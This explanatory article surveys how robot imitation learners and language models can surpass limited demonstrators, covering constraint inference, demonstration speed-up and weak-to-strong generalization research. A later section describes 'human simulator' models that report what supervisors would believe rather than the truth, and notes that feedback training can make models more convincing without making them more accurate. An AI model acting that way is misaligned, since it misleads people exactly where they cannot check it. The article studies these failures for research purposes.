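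The method plans the behaviour with the lowest weighted cost for a given set of weights and compares it with the demonstrations. It then increases the weights of the costs on which the learner does worse than the demonstrations, and plans again. The guarantee is stronger when fewer demonstrations still affect the result. If 50 of 200 training demonstrations still affect the result, the learner should beat at least 75% of new demonstrations on every cost, on average over possible training sets.

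Ziebart and colleagues tested this on 20 people who each moved a computer cursor to 300 targets. The six costs were sums of the squared distance from the target, speed and acceleration, each in two directions. The planned movements beat 78% of new demonstrations on all six costs, while maximum entropy inverse reinforcement learning beat 50%. Removing the slowest training examples raised the 50% to 72%.

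The engineer must specify which quantities are costs, meaning that less of each is better, but not their relative importance, which can even differ between demonstrators. The method also needs the dynamics or a simulator. If the number of moves is a listed cost and the planner uses the learner's own dynamics, the learner on the grid would take the diagonal even if every demonstrator had followed the edge. But if the engineer leaves out a cost, such as noise, the method does nothing to keep it low.

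The original method has to solve a planning problem for each set of cost weights, which is impractical for many realistic tasks. *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing* (2025) instead minimises subdominance over a more flexible class of policies, so the learner isn't restricted to behaviour that is optimal for some set of weights.

### Running the demonstrated task faster

Slowness is the easiest to measure of the limits that demonstrators share. Li, Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Faster Imitation by Re-timing Demonstrations Within the Controller Limit*, found that people steering a simulated arm used a third to two thirds of the movement it allowed at each step. They moved 0.88 to 1.33 times as fast far from the object as near it, so caution around the object explains little of the slowness.

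Merging every two recorded commands into one and retraining can speed up execution, but success rates can drop sharply when the merged commands exceed the arm's limits. Suppose the arm can move 5 centimetres per step, and the recorded commands are 2, 2, 4, 3, 1 and 1 centimetres. Merging them in pairs gives 4, 7 and 2. The controller cuts the 7 to 5, so the arm ends up 2 centimetres short of the recorded position, and the policy has to choose its next action from an unfamiliar state.

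Li, Liu and Zhao merge consecutive commands only while their sum stays within the limit. If each merge can combine at most two commands, the example becomes 4, 4, 4 and 1, so four steps replace six. They tested the method in simulation with this same cap of two and 200 attempts per task. The step counts are averages over successful attempts, and the controller takes 20 steps per second:

| Task | Original speed | Every two commands merged | Merged within the limit |
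|---|---|---|---|
| Put a can in a bin | 92%, 110 steps | 60%, 83 steps | 96%, 92 steps |
| Fit a nut on a square peg | 62%, 168 steps | 64%, 110 steps | 76%, 115 steps |
| Hang a tool on a frame | 16%, 536 steps | 0% | 24%, 339 steps |

On the can task, Li, Liu and Zhao also merged commands at random places, matching the overall speed-up of their own method when it could merge up to four commands at a time. Random merging succeeded 84% of the time, compared with 96% for their method, so it matters which commands are merged.

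The results were less favourable for a stronger type of policy, which generates actions by flow matching. With up to four commands per merge, its success fell from 96% to 90% on the can task and from 85% to 70% on the nut task. In the table, speeding up may seem not to reduce success partly because the simpler policy had more room to improve.

*DemoSpeedup* (2025) chooses which parts of a demonstration to speed up by first training a policy at normal speed and measuring how unpredictable its actions are. It reports policies up to three times faster with the same or higher success rates, and attributes the gains to the policy making fewer decisions. Li, Liu and Zhao tried this method on their tasks and it did worse than their rule, because the arm was often already moving fast in the unpredictable stretches. They ran their version only in simulation, so it doesn't refute the original results.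 *VOLT* (2026) uses video and language to find segments that are safe to speed up. In its example, speeding up a whole demonstration spills the water, so the robot moves faster only while reaching for the cup.

*SAIL* (2025) changes how the robot executes the policy without changing the demonstrations. It tracks the motion more precisely, allows for hardware delays, and slows down for complicated movements. Across 12 tasks, it ran up to 4 times faster than the demonstrations in simulation and up to 3.2 times faster on real robots. Li, Liu and Zhao achieved smaller speed-ups, between 1.25 and 1.89 times, partly because they kept the standard controller and its limit.

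None of these methods needs a reward, but they correct little in a demonstration besides its slow pace. On the grid, suppose the learner can move at most one square horizontally and one vertically per step. It can't merge two moves to the right, but it can merge the last move right and the first move down into one diagonal move. The learner would then cross in seven moves, following the edge except for that diagonal.

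### Practising after imitation

The learner usually has to practise to find a new route. Starting from an imitated policy helps because a random policy rarely reaches the goal to earn a reward. On the grid, a cloned policy reaches the goal every time. If it then tries a diagonal at the corner, its return rises from 0.48 to 0.53, and cutting further inside raises it to 0.59, 0.66 and 0.73. The reward depends only on reaching the goal, so the learner isn't penalised for entering unfamiliar squares.

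In MAIL, the cloth-folding system described earlier, that reward was based on the cloth's final state, while in GRIP it was based on progress inferred from the demonstrations. According to *AdaTempo* (2026), *SpeedTuning* uses reinforcement learning only to choose how fast to run a policy, so it has much less to learn than a method that must find a new route.

Practice doesn't guarantee a large improvement. Brown and colleagues note that learners given poor demonstrations and then trained on the true reward often still struggle to do much better than the demonstrator. They also describe an Atari system that combined demonstrations with thousands of human comparisons but often did significantly worse than its demonstrator. They blame a part of its training objective that assigned higher value to the demonstrator's actions than to the alternatives. Keeping an objective like this during practice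 can also preserve the demonstrator's limits, so it makes sense to phase it out once the learner can reach the goal.

People can also correct a robot during practice by taking over when it is about to fail. This gives the learner examples from situations that the original recordings missed. But if the person uses the same one-axis joystick, the corrections contain no diagonal moves either. If the learner records only that the person stepped in, and treats this as a penalty, it avoids copying the joystick's limits but gets less information about what to do instead.

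### What each approach needs

| Approach | Extra information | Practice | Effect on a shared limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| T-REX | Rankings of the demonstrations | Reinforcement learning | Can exceed it if the rankings show what matters |
| D-REX and SSRR | None from people, but noise must make performance worse | Noisy runs, then reinforcement learning | May mistake the limit for a preference |
| Subdominance minimisation | A list of costs | Planning with known dynamics, or a simulator | Can exceed it on the listed costs |
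| Merging commands within the limit | The controller's limit | None beyond retraining the policy | Removes slowness but keeps most of the route |
| Reinforcement learning after imitation | A success signal or score | Often a great deal | Can exceed it if the learner finds a better way |

If a robot's only problem is that it is slow, merging commands is the easiest option to try, since it needs no new judgements from people. A success signal is more useful when the route itself is poor, provided the robot can practise safely or in a simulator. An engineer could also combine the two by starting reinforcement learning from a policy trained on the faster recordings, so that less of the practice goes into learning that the arm can move faster.

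## Checking what the learner copied and what it dropped

A learner that improves on its demonstrator can make two mistakes. It can copy behaviour that came only from the demonstrator's limits, such as a detour that only the joystick made necessary. It can also drop behaviour that reflected a preference, such as a detour around a wet floor, because that behaviour looked like the result of a limit. Methods that keep less of the demonstrator's behaviour make the first mistake less likely and the second more likely, so an engineer has to test for both.

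### Three reasons for a slow demonstration

Speed is the hardest case, because slow recordings look much alike whatever made them slow. Suppose every recording shows a robot arm carrying a wine glass at 10 centimetres per second, although the arm can move at 50. A different change would speed the person up in each of these cases:

| Why the recordings are slow | What would speed the person up | What the learner should do |
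|---|---|---|
| The joystick is awkward | Better controls | Go faster |
| The arm has a safety cap | A higher cap, tried in a simulator | Keep to the cap while the reason for it holds |
| The glass is fragile | A plastic cup instead of the glass | Stay slow when carrying glass |

The safety cap is easy to misjudge. If people go faster without it, somebody else chose the slow speed, perhaps because visitors walk past the arm. In their simulated tests, Li and colleagues limited the demonstrator's actions to imitate robots whose operators restrict demonstrations "for safety and reliability", and counted it as a success when the learner exceeded those limits. Exceeding them is harmless in a simulated maze, but on a real arm it could mean that the learner has dropped a precaution.

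Methods that speed up demonstrations look for signs of care in the recordings. *DemoSpeedup* assumes that a stretch needs precision if operators behave consistently there. *ESPADA* (2025) argues that this rule misclassifies repetitive scooping as precise work. In its own tests on real robots, *ESPADA* ran the precise stretches at twice their original speed and the others at four times. *SAIL* slows down where the motion is complicated or the gripper opens or closes. Carrying a full cup in a straight line shows neither sign, although the demonstrator had a good reason to go slowly.

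Testing the task at several speeds gives more direct evidence. In *Does Imitation Learning Preserve Temporal Robustness in Dexterous Manipulation?* (2026), even the expert succeeded less often at higher speeds. Policies trained on more demonstrations did better at normal speed but not clearly better at double speed, although every training set covered the full range of demonstrated speeds. An engineer should therefore measure success at the speed the robot will use.

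### What the demonstrator never had to avoid

If a demonstrator cannot perform a harmful action, its recordings contain no evidence that a learner capable of that action should avoid it.

For example, suppose a thin glass pole stands on the five-by-five grid, at the point where the second and third squares of the main diagonal touch. A demonstrator that moves in four directions travels between the centres of adjacent squares, so it stays at least half a square away from the pole. Even if the recordings included all 70 eight-move routes, they would be the same with or without the pole, but a learner that takes the four-move diagonal would knock the pole over.

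By the usual measures, this learner is an improvement. It always arrives in half as many moves, and its return rises because the reward doesn't include the pole. A search for unfamiliar squares finds none because the recordings cover the whole board; only the steps between squares are new.

If the demonstrator could have moved diagonally but went around the pole, the recordings would contain some evidence of the danger, and a better method might have found it. A silent constraint leaves no such evidence, so no method can find it in the recordings. The information has to come from another source, such as a person who knows about the pole.

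### Inferring what was forbidden

When a constraint leaves evidence, constraint inference tries to recover it by looking for higher-reward behaviours that the demonstrator passed up. Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning can instead build the constraint's effects into the reward it infers. *Identifiability and Generalizability in Constrained Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2023) warns that such a reward may fail once the constraint is gone.

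Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, start with a known reward and a model of the task without the constraints. The model gives each route $\xi$ a probability $P(\xi)$ proportional to $e^{R(\xi)}$, where $R(\xi)$ is its total reward. A constraint $C$ bans a state, an action or some feature of the environment. If $X(C)$ is the set of routes it rules out, the method looks for

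$$\max_C \sum_{\xi \in X(C)} P(\xi) \quad \text{such that } X(C) \text{ contains no demonstration}$$

The best constraint rules out the most behaviour that the model predicted but no demonstrator showed. The method adds one constraint at a time and stops when another would barely improve the match between the model and the demonstrations. Without a limit like this, the best-fitting set of constraints would forbid everything the demonstrators didn't do.

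On a nine-by-nine grid with 100 demonstrations, the method found several true constraints but missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left, which the agent would rarely have done anyway because it was heading right. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a loose stopping rule, many of the inferred bans were false. In a test with 16 people walking around an obstacle, the method detected the obstacle but also banned three squares outside it.

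Scobee and Sastry count a behaviour as constrained if it is infeasible or prohibited. In their example, a car can't accelerate faster than 4 metres per second squared because of its engine, and mustn't exceed 100 kilometres per hour because of the law. The distinction doesn't matter for predicting what this car will do, but a learner with a stronger engine should drop the first constraint and keep the second.

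*Learning Unknown Constraints without Unsafe Data via Optimality and Counterfactual Regularization* (Zhang, Chou and Chiu, 2026) uses a similar comparison for continuous movements. Its method, CF-KKT, learns a model of the dynamics from the demonstrations, then randomly changes the actions in a short stretch of a recording. If the model predicts a higher return for the changed version, including an estimate of later rewards, CF-KKT treats that version as an example of forbidden behaviour. This assumes that the demonstrator did the best it was allowed to do, so anything better must have broken a rule.

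In four simulated mazes, the forbidden regions inferred by CF-KKT had an average overlap of 0.71 with the true ones, measured as the area the two shared divided by the total area they covered. The average was 0.43 for ICSDICE, an earlier method that also received recordings of behavior that might have broken the rules. CF-KKT needs the reward in advance, and its comparisons are accurate only if its model of the dynamics is.

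### Whose abilities the comparison should use

Like reward inference, these comparisons give wrong results if the option set includes behaviour the demonstrator was incapable of. Suppose the recordings on the grid with the pole contain each of the 70 eight-move routes once, and the reward is −1 per move. If the model wrongly includes diagonal moves toward the goal, it assigns about 96% of the probability to routes with at least one diagonal. No recording contains one, so Scobee and Sastry's method bans diagonals. The ban happens to protect the pole, but it also stops the learner from taking any diagonal shortcut.

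If the model includes only the demonstrator's four directions, it predicts that each of the 70 routes will appear equally often. This matches the recordings, so the method infers no bans. That conclusion is right given the evidence, but it leaves the pole unprotected.

CF-KKT could make the same mistake with a constrained demonstrator, because it lets the changed actions use the full range from −1 to 1. If an interface had limited the demonstrator to a tenth of that range, CF-KKT could find faster behaviour that was never available to the demonstrator and mark it as forbidden. The changed actions should stay within the demonstrator's own limits.

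A constraint inferred from demonstrations may not transfer to a different learner, even if the inference used the right dynamics. *Your Learned Constraint is Secretly a Backward Reachable Tube* (Qadri, Swamy and colleagues, 2025) shows that constraint inference finds the states from which the demonstrator can't avoid failure, which can be a much larger set than the failures themselves. Avoiding either set produces the same behaviour, so safe recordings aren't enough to distinguish them.

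Suppose a car drives straight toward a wall at 20 metres per second, and its brakes slow it by 4 metres per second every second. It needs 50 metres to stop, so no safe recording shows it going that fast within 50 metres of the wall. The constraint inferred from these recordings rules out that speed anywhere in those 50 metres, though the only real failure is hitting the wall. A learner with brakes twice as strong can stop in 25 metres, but if it adopts the constraint, it will brake far too early because it has copied a limit set by the demonstrator's weaker brakes.

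Qadri and colleagues tested the idea with two simulated cars steering around a round obstacle, using about 200 demonstrations. The inferred forbidden region was larger for the less agile car, and for both cars it resembled the region where a collision was unavoidable.

They suggest collecting demonstrations under several dynamics, inferring a constraint from each, and keeping only the states that all the constraints forbid. In the braking example, combining the constraints from the two cars would reduce the forbidden distance from 50 metres to 25. But this could remove a real constraint. If one demonstrator could never get near a dangerous state, the constraint inferred from its recordings wouldn't include that state, so the combined constraint wouldn't either, even if every other demonstrator had carefully avoided it.

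Sometimes the demonstrator's abilities are unknown too. *Watch, Infer, Coordinate* (2026) infers a robot's physical limits from recordings of it working with a partner who compensates for them. The partner's adjustments can reveal a limit that the robot's actions don't. The method still requires assumptions about how both choose their actions.

### Testing the learner before deployment

The first test is to lift the constraint for some demonstrators. One way to do this is the comparison of two interfaces described earlier, ideally with the same people using both in random order. Scobee and Sastry made a similar comparison in their walking experiment, where they first estimated the reward from people who crossed the room without the obstacle.

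Lifting every constraint in turn can take many demonstrations. In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) propose cycling through the available dynamics to estimate the reward roughly, then choosing the dynamics that will most reduce the remaining uncertainty. This significantly reduced the number of demonstrations their method needed.

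According to *Identifiability and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022), a reward inferred from experts in two environments with different dynamics works in a third if an expert in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward. But this guarantee depends on perfect experts and an exact fit. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives an example where two experts are both nearly optimal for the exact opposite of the true reward. A learner that trains on this opposite reward in a new environment can do very badly, so an inferred reward still needs testing even when it fits the recordings well.

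The second test varies the learner's abilities while the task stays fixed. The engineer trains the learner once with the demonstrator's limits and once with its own full abilities. If the two policies behave alike, either the extra abilities don't help with this task or the learner has copied a limit. The engineer can find out which by hand-programming a shortcut that uses the extra abilities and seeing whether it works better. If the policies differ, the engineer should check whether each difference drops a precaution the demonstrator took.

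Li and colleagues ran the first test in the maze, where they widened the demonstrator's range of actions, and the second on the simulated Fetch arm. They compared the settings by average episode length, which gives little information about what else the learner changed.

Next, the engineer runs the policy in a simulator and lists every state, and every step between states, that no demonstration contains. On the grid with the pole, a list of states alone would miss all four diagonal moves, because they connect squares that the demonstrations also visit. The check works even if the simulation leaves out the pole, because the moves are new either way.

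People should then watch the learner's run beside a demonstration, with the new steps marked, and say what could go wrong. People who work in the room are the most likely to know about the pole. An overall rating is less useful, since a fast and otherwise smooth run may get a high rating despite one dangerous moment.

The engineer can turn each objection into a penalty or a ban and retrain the learner. The new policy may rely on a different shortcut, so it needs the same checks. When a constraint is unstated, this review is often the only way to catch a violation before it causes an accident.

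### What the usual measures hide

Return measures only what the reward includes. In one of the mazes used by Zhang and colleagues, a planner that knew the true constraints had a return of −58.2 and spent 2% of its steps in forbidden states. A planner using the constraints inferred by ICSDICE had a higher return, −45.8, but spent 17% of its steps in forbidden states.

Success rate would hardly have revealed the problem, because the second planner still reached the goal from about 19 of 20 starting points. It also doesn't show whether the learner copied the demonstrator's limits. Counting violations alone can miss failures to reach the goal. In another maze, an imitation policy spent 0.1% of its steps in forbidden states but reached the goal from 5 of 20 starting points.

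Average episode length mixes speed with reliability when failed attempts count as the maximum length, as they do in the results of Li and colleagues. Suppose the maximum is 400 steps. A policy that succeeds in 80 steps 95% of the time and otherwise fails averages 96 steps, which looks better than a policy that always succeeds in 100. Averaging only the successful attempts makes a policy that succeeds only from easy starting points look fast. It is better to report both the success rate and the length of successful attempts for each starting point.

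Scoring a learner by its distance from the demonstrations can penalise the right behaviour. Takebayashi and colleagues use the Hausdorff distance, which is the largest gap between any point on one path and the nearest point on the other. This is reasonable when the aim is to follow feasible demonstrations. But on the grid, a learner that copies the edge route has a distance of 0, while one that takes the diagonal has a distance of about 2.8 squares. The measure also ignores timing. In their mixed-speed test, the fast and slow demonstrations followed nearly the same path, so the distance couldn't show which speed a policy had copied.

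The share of the learner's actions that were unavailable to the demonstrator shows only that the learner uses its extra range. A learner that acts at random also scores highly on this measure.

### Symptoms, causes and remedies

The same symptom can have several causes, so the table gives a likely one and a remedy to try first.

| Symptom | Likely cause | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| The learner repeats a detour that disappears when demonstrators get better controls | Copied limit | Use a progress reward, or train on the new recordings |
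| The learner behaves the same with and without its extra abilities | Copied limit, or abilities that don't help | Program a shortcut by hand and compare |
| The learner finishes sooner but spills or breaks things | Discarded care for the object | Add a cost for the damage and slow down the relevant stretch |
| The learner moves faster than a safety cap allowed | The method treated the cap as the demonstrator's limit | Find out why the cap exists and enforce it during training and use |
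| The inferred constraints ban every move the demonstrator lacked | The comparison used the learner's abilities | Repeat it with the demonstrator's dynamics |
| The learner brakes or turns away much too early | The constraint came from a less agile demonstrator | Infer the constraint again from more agile demonstrators |
| The learner causes damage in a way no demonstrator could have | Silent constraint | Add a rule, then have people review the other new steps |
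| Return is high, but people object to the behaviour | The reward leaves out something they care about | Ask what is wrong, add it to the reward and test again |
| The average episode is short, but some attempts fail | Fast successes hide the failures | Report success and length separately for each starting point |

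## AI systems learning from people less capable than they are

Language models also learn from demonstrations. In pretraining, they learn to predict the next word in a huge amount of text, most of it written by people. Developers then train them further on answers that people wrote or labelled, and on people's ratings of the model's own answers. All of this data reflects what people want, but also what they know, notice and can do. Someone who gives a summary a high rating may like how short it is, or may have missed that it gives the wrong date.

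A model that imitates this data can copy its demonstrators' limits, as a robot can, but the two cases differ. A constrained robot demonstrator usually still reaches the goal, though by a poor route, while a person with a false belief gives a wrong answer. An engineer can look up what a joystick allows, but there is no specification for human memory or attention, and a limit may go unnoticed until someone more capable finds the mistake. Robot recordings also tend to end in a state that shows the task succeeded, such as a cup on its saucer, but a plan for a new school or advice about a contract has no such end state.

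A pretrained model has an advantage over a robot that has to learn its task from recordings, because the model may already have learned the right answers from other text. If so, the labels only have to indicate which of its abilities people want it to use.

### Modelling human mistakes

Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argues that goal inference is far from solved even in a version meant to be as easy as possible. In this version, the AI has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It only has to find a reasonable description of what that person wants.

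With the table, the AI can act exactly as the person would, but no better. To do better, it needs a model of the person's mistakes to identify which parts of the behaviour to correct. Most inverse reinforcement learning uses the simple model described earlier, in which people choose randomly with a bias toward better actions. Real decisions come from a complicated mix of habits, feelings and shortcuts, and Christiano doubts that describing how they fall short of rational choice is any easier than describing all of human behaviour.

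Armstrong and Mindermann's result confirms that more data doesn't help. Christiano accepts that simple models of human error are good enough for narrow tasks like driving from one place to another, but he is concerned about tasks like designing a city, where people want the AI to do better than any expert.

One approach is to model the limits on people's thinking explicitly. Suppose a borrower picks the more expensive of two loans when comparing them takes a long calculation, but picks the cheaper one when the totals are printed. An AI that assumes she always chooses well has to conclude that she sometimes prefers to pay more. If it allows for her limited ability to calculate, it can give more weight to the choice she made when she could see the totals.

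*Modeling the Mistakes of Boundedly Rational Agents* (2021) simulates people who plan only a few steps ahead, so they may lock themselves out because they didn't think to bring the keys. They also sometimes confuse one goal with a similar one, or do something they hadn't planned. In MIT CSAIL's *Building machines that better understand human goals*, the researcher Vikash Mansinghka explains that inferring someone's goal doesn't require thinking further ahead than they do. An AI system can therefore infer what people were aiming for even when their plans were too shortsighted to work.

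Such a model covers only the mistakes that someone thought to include, so it would miss a different one, such as a rater trusting any answer that sounds confident. The AI could instead try to learn the mistakes from data. In an interview with Filan (2020), Rohin Shah discusses an attempt to learn people's biases and goals at the same time. Like learning a person's false beliefs about the controls, this needs extra evidence, such as tasks with known goals.

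*On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (Hong, Bhatia and Dragan, 2022) examines how accurate the model of human mistakes has to be. If small errors in the model can ruin the inferred reward, even good psychology may not be enough. The five-by-five grid gives some reason to worry, since a single wrongly assumed option there misled the learner.

Other replies are meant to work without a full model of people's mistakes. The AI could observe how people's choices change when they get more information and time to think, then extrapolate. This assumes that people's choices improve with thought and eventually settle. The AI could instead model only the mistakes that might lead people to approve something catastrophic, which assumes that someone can identify those mistakes in advance.

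### Weak-to-strong generalization

A capable model might not need a description of its supervisor's mistakes if it already understands the task well enough to recognise what the labels were getting at. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, tested this idea at OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. They used a small language model in place of the person, so that they could measure the results against correct answers:

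1. They trained a small model on correct labels. This weak supervisor then labelled new examples, making some mistakes.
2. They trained a much larger model, the student, on the supervisor's labels.
3. They trained another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find out how well it could do. This is the ceiling.

Their main measure is the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{weak supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{weak supervisor}}$$

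If the supervisor gets 60% of answers right, the ceiling is 90% and the student gets 75%, the PGR is $15/30 = 0.5$. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of 0.

The models belonged to the GPT-4 family, and the largest used about ten million times as much computing power in pretraining as the smallest. Students nearly always beat their supervisors, but by how much depended on the task:

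| Task | PGR from training directly on the weak labels | What helped most |
|---|---|---|
| 22 standard language tasks | Above 0.2 even with very weak supervisors, and often above 0.5 for the largest students | Rewarding the student for confident answers, which raised PGR from about 0.25 to nearly 0.8 with the smallest supervisor and largest student |
| Chess puzzles | Near 0 with the smallest supervisors, and above 0.4 for some small gaps in size | Training a chain of models, each slightly larger than the one that supervised it |
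| Predicting which ChatGPT answers people prefer | About 0.1, and almost never above 0.2 | First training on the answers without the ratings, which added 0.1 to 0.2 |

The confidence reward lets the student keep its own answer when that answer differs from the label. None of the additions helped on every task. The chain of models, for example, gave only small gains on the language tasks and none on predicting preferences.

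The last row is the most worrying because developers use reward models, which predict people's preferences, to train chatbots by reinforcement learning. Burns and colleagues conclude that this training will probably scale poorly to models more capable than people unless the methods improve.

### How students copy their supervisors' mistakes

A student gets its best training score by predicting the supervisor's labels, including the mistakes. With unlimited data, direct training should produce a perfect copy of the supervisor and a performance gap recovered (PGR) of 0.

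Suppose the student in the example above answers 100 yes-or-no questions, and the supervisor is right on 60 of them. The student agrees with the supervisor on 57 of those 60, and on 22 of the 40 that the supervisor got wrong. It is right on the other 18, so it gets $57 + 18 = 75$ right in total, although it has copied more than half of the supervisor's mistakes. It agrees with the supervisor on 79 questions, while a perfect student would agree on only 60. Agreement well above the supervisor's accuracy is therefore a sign of copying, and Burns and colleagues found such agreement in all three groups of tasks.

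They also found that when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell within the first pass through the training data. Stopping training at the peak would have raised PGR by about 0.15 on the language tasks and 0.05 on predicting preferences. But finding the peak requires correct labels, which nobody would have for questions beyond human ability.

Larger students copied fewer of their supervisors' mistakes than smaller ones did. This may not hold when the supervisors are people, because pretraining on human text trains a model to predict humans, whereas the students had no special training in predicting small language models. Burns and colleagues acknowledge that their results may be too optimistic for this reason. The results may also be too optimistic because the pretraining text probably included people discussing similar questions, which would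 make the right answers unusually easy to bring out.

In a test of the second concern, AlexNet, an old image classifier, labeled pictures for a network that had learned from images without any labels. The student still did much better than AlexNet, so the effect doesn't depend entirely on the student having seen the answers beforehand.

A student model's internal activations can also encode correct answers that the model doesn't give. On some of the language tasks, Burns and colleagues used correct labels to train a linear classifier on the large model's activations. The classifier was 72% accurate on the original model and 78% accurate on a model already trained on weak labels. Training the whole model on correct labels gave 82% accuracy. Training on weak labels had therefore made the correct answers easier to extract from the activations, even though the student's own outputs were less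 accurate than the classifier's.

### Theory and newer methods

In mathematical work on simpler models, a student's ability to improve on its teacher depends mostly on whether the teacher's errors are random or systematic. This is the same distinction as between random errors and shared limits in robot demonstrations. *Improved Scaling Laws via Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Ridge Regression* (2026) shows that when the teacher's error is mostly variance, a student can always achieve a better rate of improvement by reducing that variance. Reducing bias, the part of the error that doesn't average out, requires further conditions. In *What Makes a Strong Model?* (2026), the student filters out the teacher's noise, but the teacher's blind spots still limit the student's performance.

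*Quadratic Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Random Feature Networks via Random Matrix Theory* (Oliveira and Paquette, 2026) finds that in the best case the student's error scales as the square of the teacher's. Cutting the teacher's error to a tenth would then cut the student's to a hundredth. Under other conditions, the improvement is smaller or disappears.

Giving a student more of its teacher's labels can make it perform worse. Zeinalpour and Najafi (2026), in *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, study a linear model in which the student learns too little from too few labels and picks up the teacher's noise from too many. Between those limits, the student beats the teacher even though it is no more capable. Similarly, Oh, Song and Yun (2025), in *From Linear to Nonlinear*, find that with plenty of data a student corrects the teacher's labels early in training,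 but overtraining can then reduce its performance. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) also advises against training for too long.

*Does Weak-to-strong Generalization Happen under Spurious Correlations?* (2025) adds that the gain grows as the teacher and student become less similar. If this applies to language models, pretraining on human text could reduce the gain, because it makes the student more like its human teachers. But most of these results concern linear models or very simple networks, so they are more useful for explaining possible mechanisms than for predicting what a large language model will do.

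Newer methods use the weak labels more selectively. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) leaves out labels likely to harm the student, and it did better than methods that use every label. However, *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) argues that training on weak labels, either directly or after correcting them, still falls short of what is possible.

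The largest reported gains come from *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, in which Wen, Qiu and colleagues had nine Claude Opus 4.6 agents search for better methods. The teacher and student were small Qwen models, and the main task was to predict which chatbot answers people prefer. Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four earlier methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. The agents reached 0.97 after 800 hours of combined work. The agents could submit predictions for scoring without limit, which can inflate results, but their best method also reached 0.94 on checking mathematics and 0.47 on checking code.

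There is weaker evidence that the methods work on larger models. When the researchers tried one on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production systems, it improved the result by half a point, which could easily have been chance. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the study, describes the method they tried as the agents' most effective, but the full write-up identifies it as one with a PGR of 0.78.

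That method estimates how likely the teacher is to be wrong about each example, then combines the teacher's label with the strong model's prediction. In effect, it learns the kind of error model that Christiano considers essential, which is possible because the strong model's predictions provide evidence beyond the teacher's behaviour. On the production data, these predictions were too weak to correct the labels.

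### Predicting people or reporting the truth

A model that has learned to predict its supervisors can look like one that has learned to tell the truth. Suppose doctors label 1,000 scans and get 50 wrong because the signs of disease are too faint for them to see. A model that reports the true diagnosis matches 950 labels, while one that predicts what the doctors would write matches all 1,000. Training therefore favours the second. Removing the 50 wrong labels isn't enough, because both models then match all the remaining labels and training favours neither.

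Burns and colleagues call the second kind of model a human simulator, a term from earlier theoretical work by Christiano and others. A human simulator is most misleading on the questions where people need help, because nobody can catch its mistakes there. A related problem already occurs with ratings. In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) cite earlier evidence that training on human feedback can make models more convincing without making them more accurate.

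One approach is to train the model only on easy questions, where people's answers are reliable, and hope that it continues to give true answers to hard ones. Another is to use no human labels at all. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, have a pretrained model label the examples itself, looking for a set of labels that fit together. If $D$ is the labelled set, with examples $x_i$ and labels $y_i$, the method tries to maximise

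$$\alpha \sum_i \log P(y_i \mid x_i,\ \text{the rest of } D) - I(D)$$

The first part is high when the model can predict each label from all the others. $I(D)$ counts contradictions, such as marking two different answers to the same sum as correct, and $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two parts. The search starts with about eight random labels, then adds and revises labels. It keeps changes that raise the score and occasionally accepts one that lowers it.

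Training on these labels worked as well as training on correct ones for checking mathematics and recognising common misconceptions. The method was 80% accurate at guessing which of two blog posts a man wrote, compared with 60% for people. Wen and colleagues also used it to train an assistant based on Claude Sonnet 4. On average, this assistant scored as well as one trained with human labels, doing better on chat and safety and worse on mathematics and coding.

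The method can only find concepts that the model already represents strongly. It did no better than guessing when Wen and colleagues defined the better of two poems as the one that contained the word "sun". Nothing in it favors true labels, either. Labels that record what most people believe could fit together as well as the true ones, so the method might still find a human simulator. Its success with common misconceptions is some evidence against this, but people have already corrected many of those in writing, and the method may not do as well with mistakes that nobody has noticed.

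Canavan and colleagues tested several methods on data in which some other feature stands out more than the truth. In one test, the model had to choose between a correct and an incorrect solution to a mathematics problem, and the prompt included a statement that a character agreed with one of them, chosen at random. This made the methods less accurate. In another test, most methods sorted political statements by political leaning even when the question in the prompt was whether the statements were factually correct. Training mostly on correct examples, or including questions without a definite answer, also caused problems.

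No method was reliable on any of these challenges, and combining methods helped only partly. The tests used Llama 3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters, which answered without reasoning step by step. They also replaced Wen and colleagues' search with a substitute that takes less compute. Newer models may do better, but the tests show that good results on ordinary benchmarks aren't enough to establish that a method finds the truth.

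### When imitators outperform the people they imitate

A model can sometimes beat every person in its training data just by imitating them. Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Transcendence*, trained language models on records of online chess games. Models trained on players rated up to 1000 or up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500. A model trained on players rated up to 1500 didn't surpass the players it learned from.

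The improvement depended on temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's choices are. If the model gives move $a$ a probability of $q(a)$, then at temperature $\tau$ it usually plays that move with probability

$$q_\tau(a) = \frac{q(a)^{1/\tau}}{\sum_b q(b)^{1/\tau}}$$

At a sampling temperature of 1, the model plays like a mixture of the players it learned from, and it can't beat the best of them if they all face the same positions equally often. At a temperature near 0, it always plays the most common move, which amounts to a majority vote among those players.

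Suppose 40% of players find the best move in some position, and the other 60% are spread evenly over six different mistakes. Lowering the temperature of a model that imitates these players works like taking a vote among them. Going from 1 to 0.5 raises the probability of the best move from 40% to 73%, and near 0 the model always plays it. But if the 60% all make the same mistake, a temperature of 0.5 lowers the probability of the best move to 31%, and near 0 the model never plays it.

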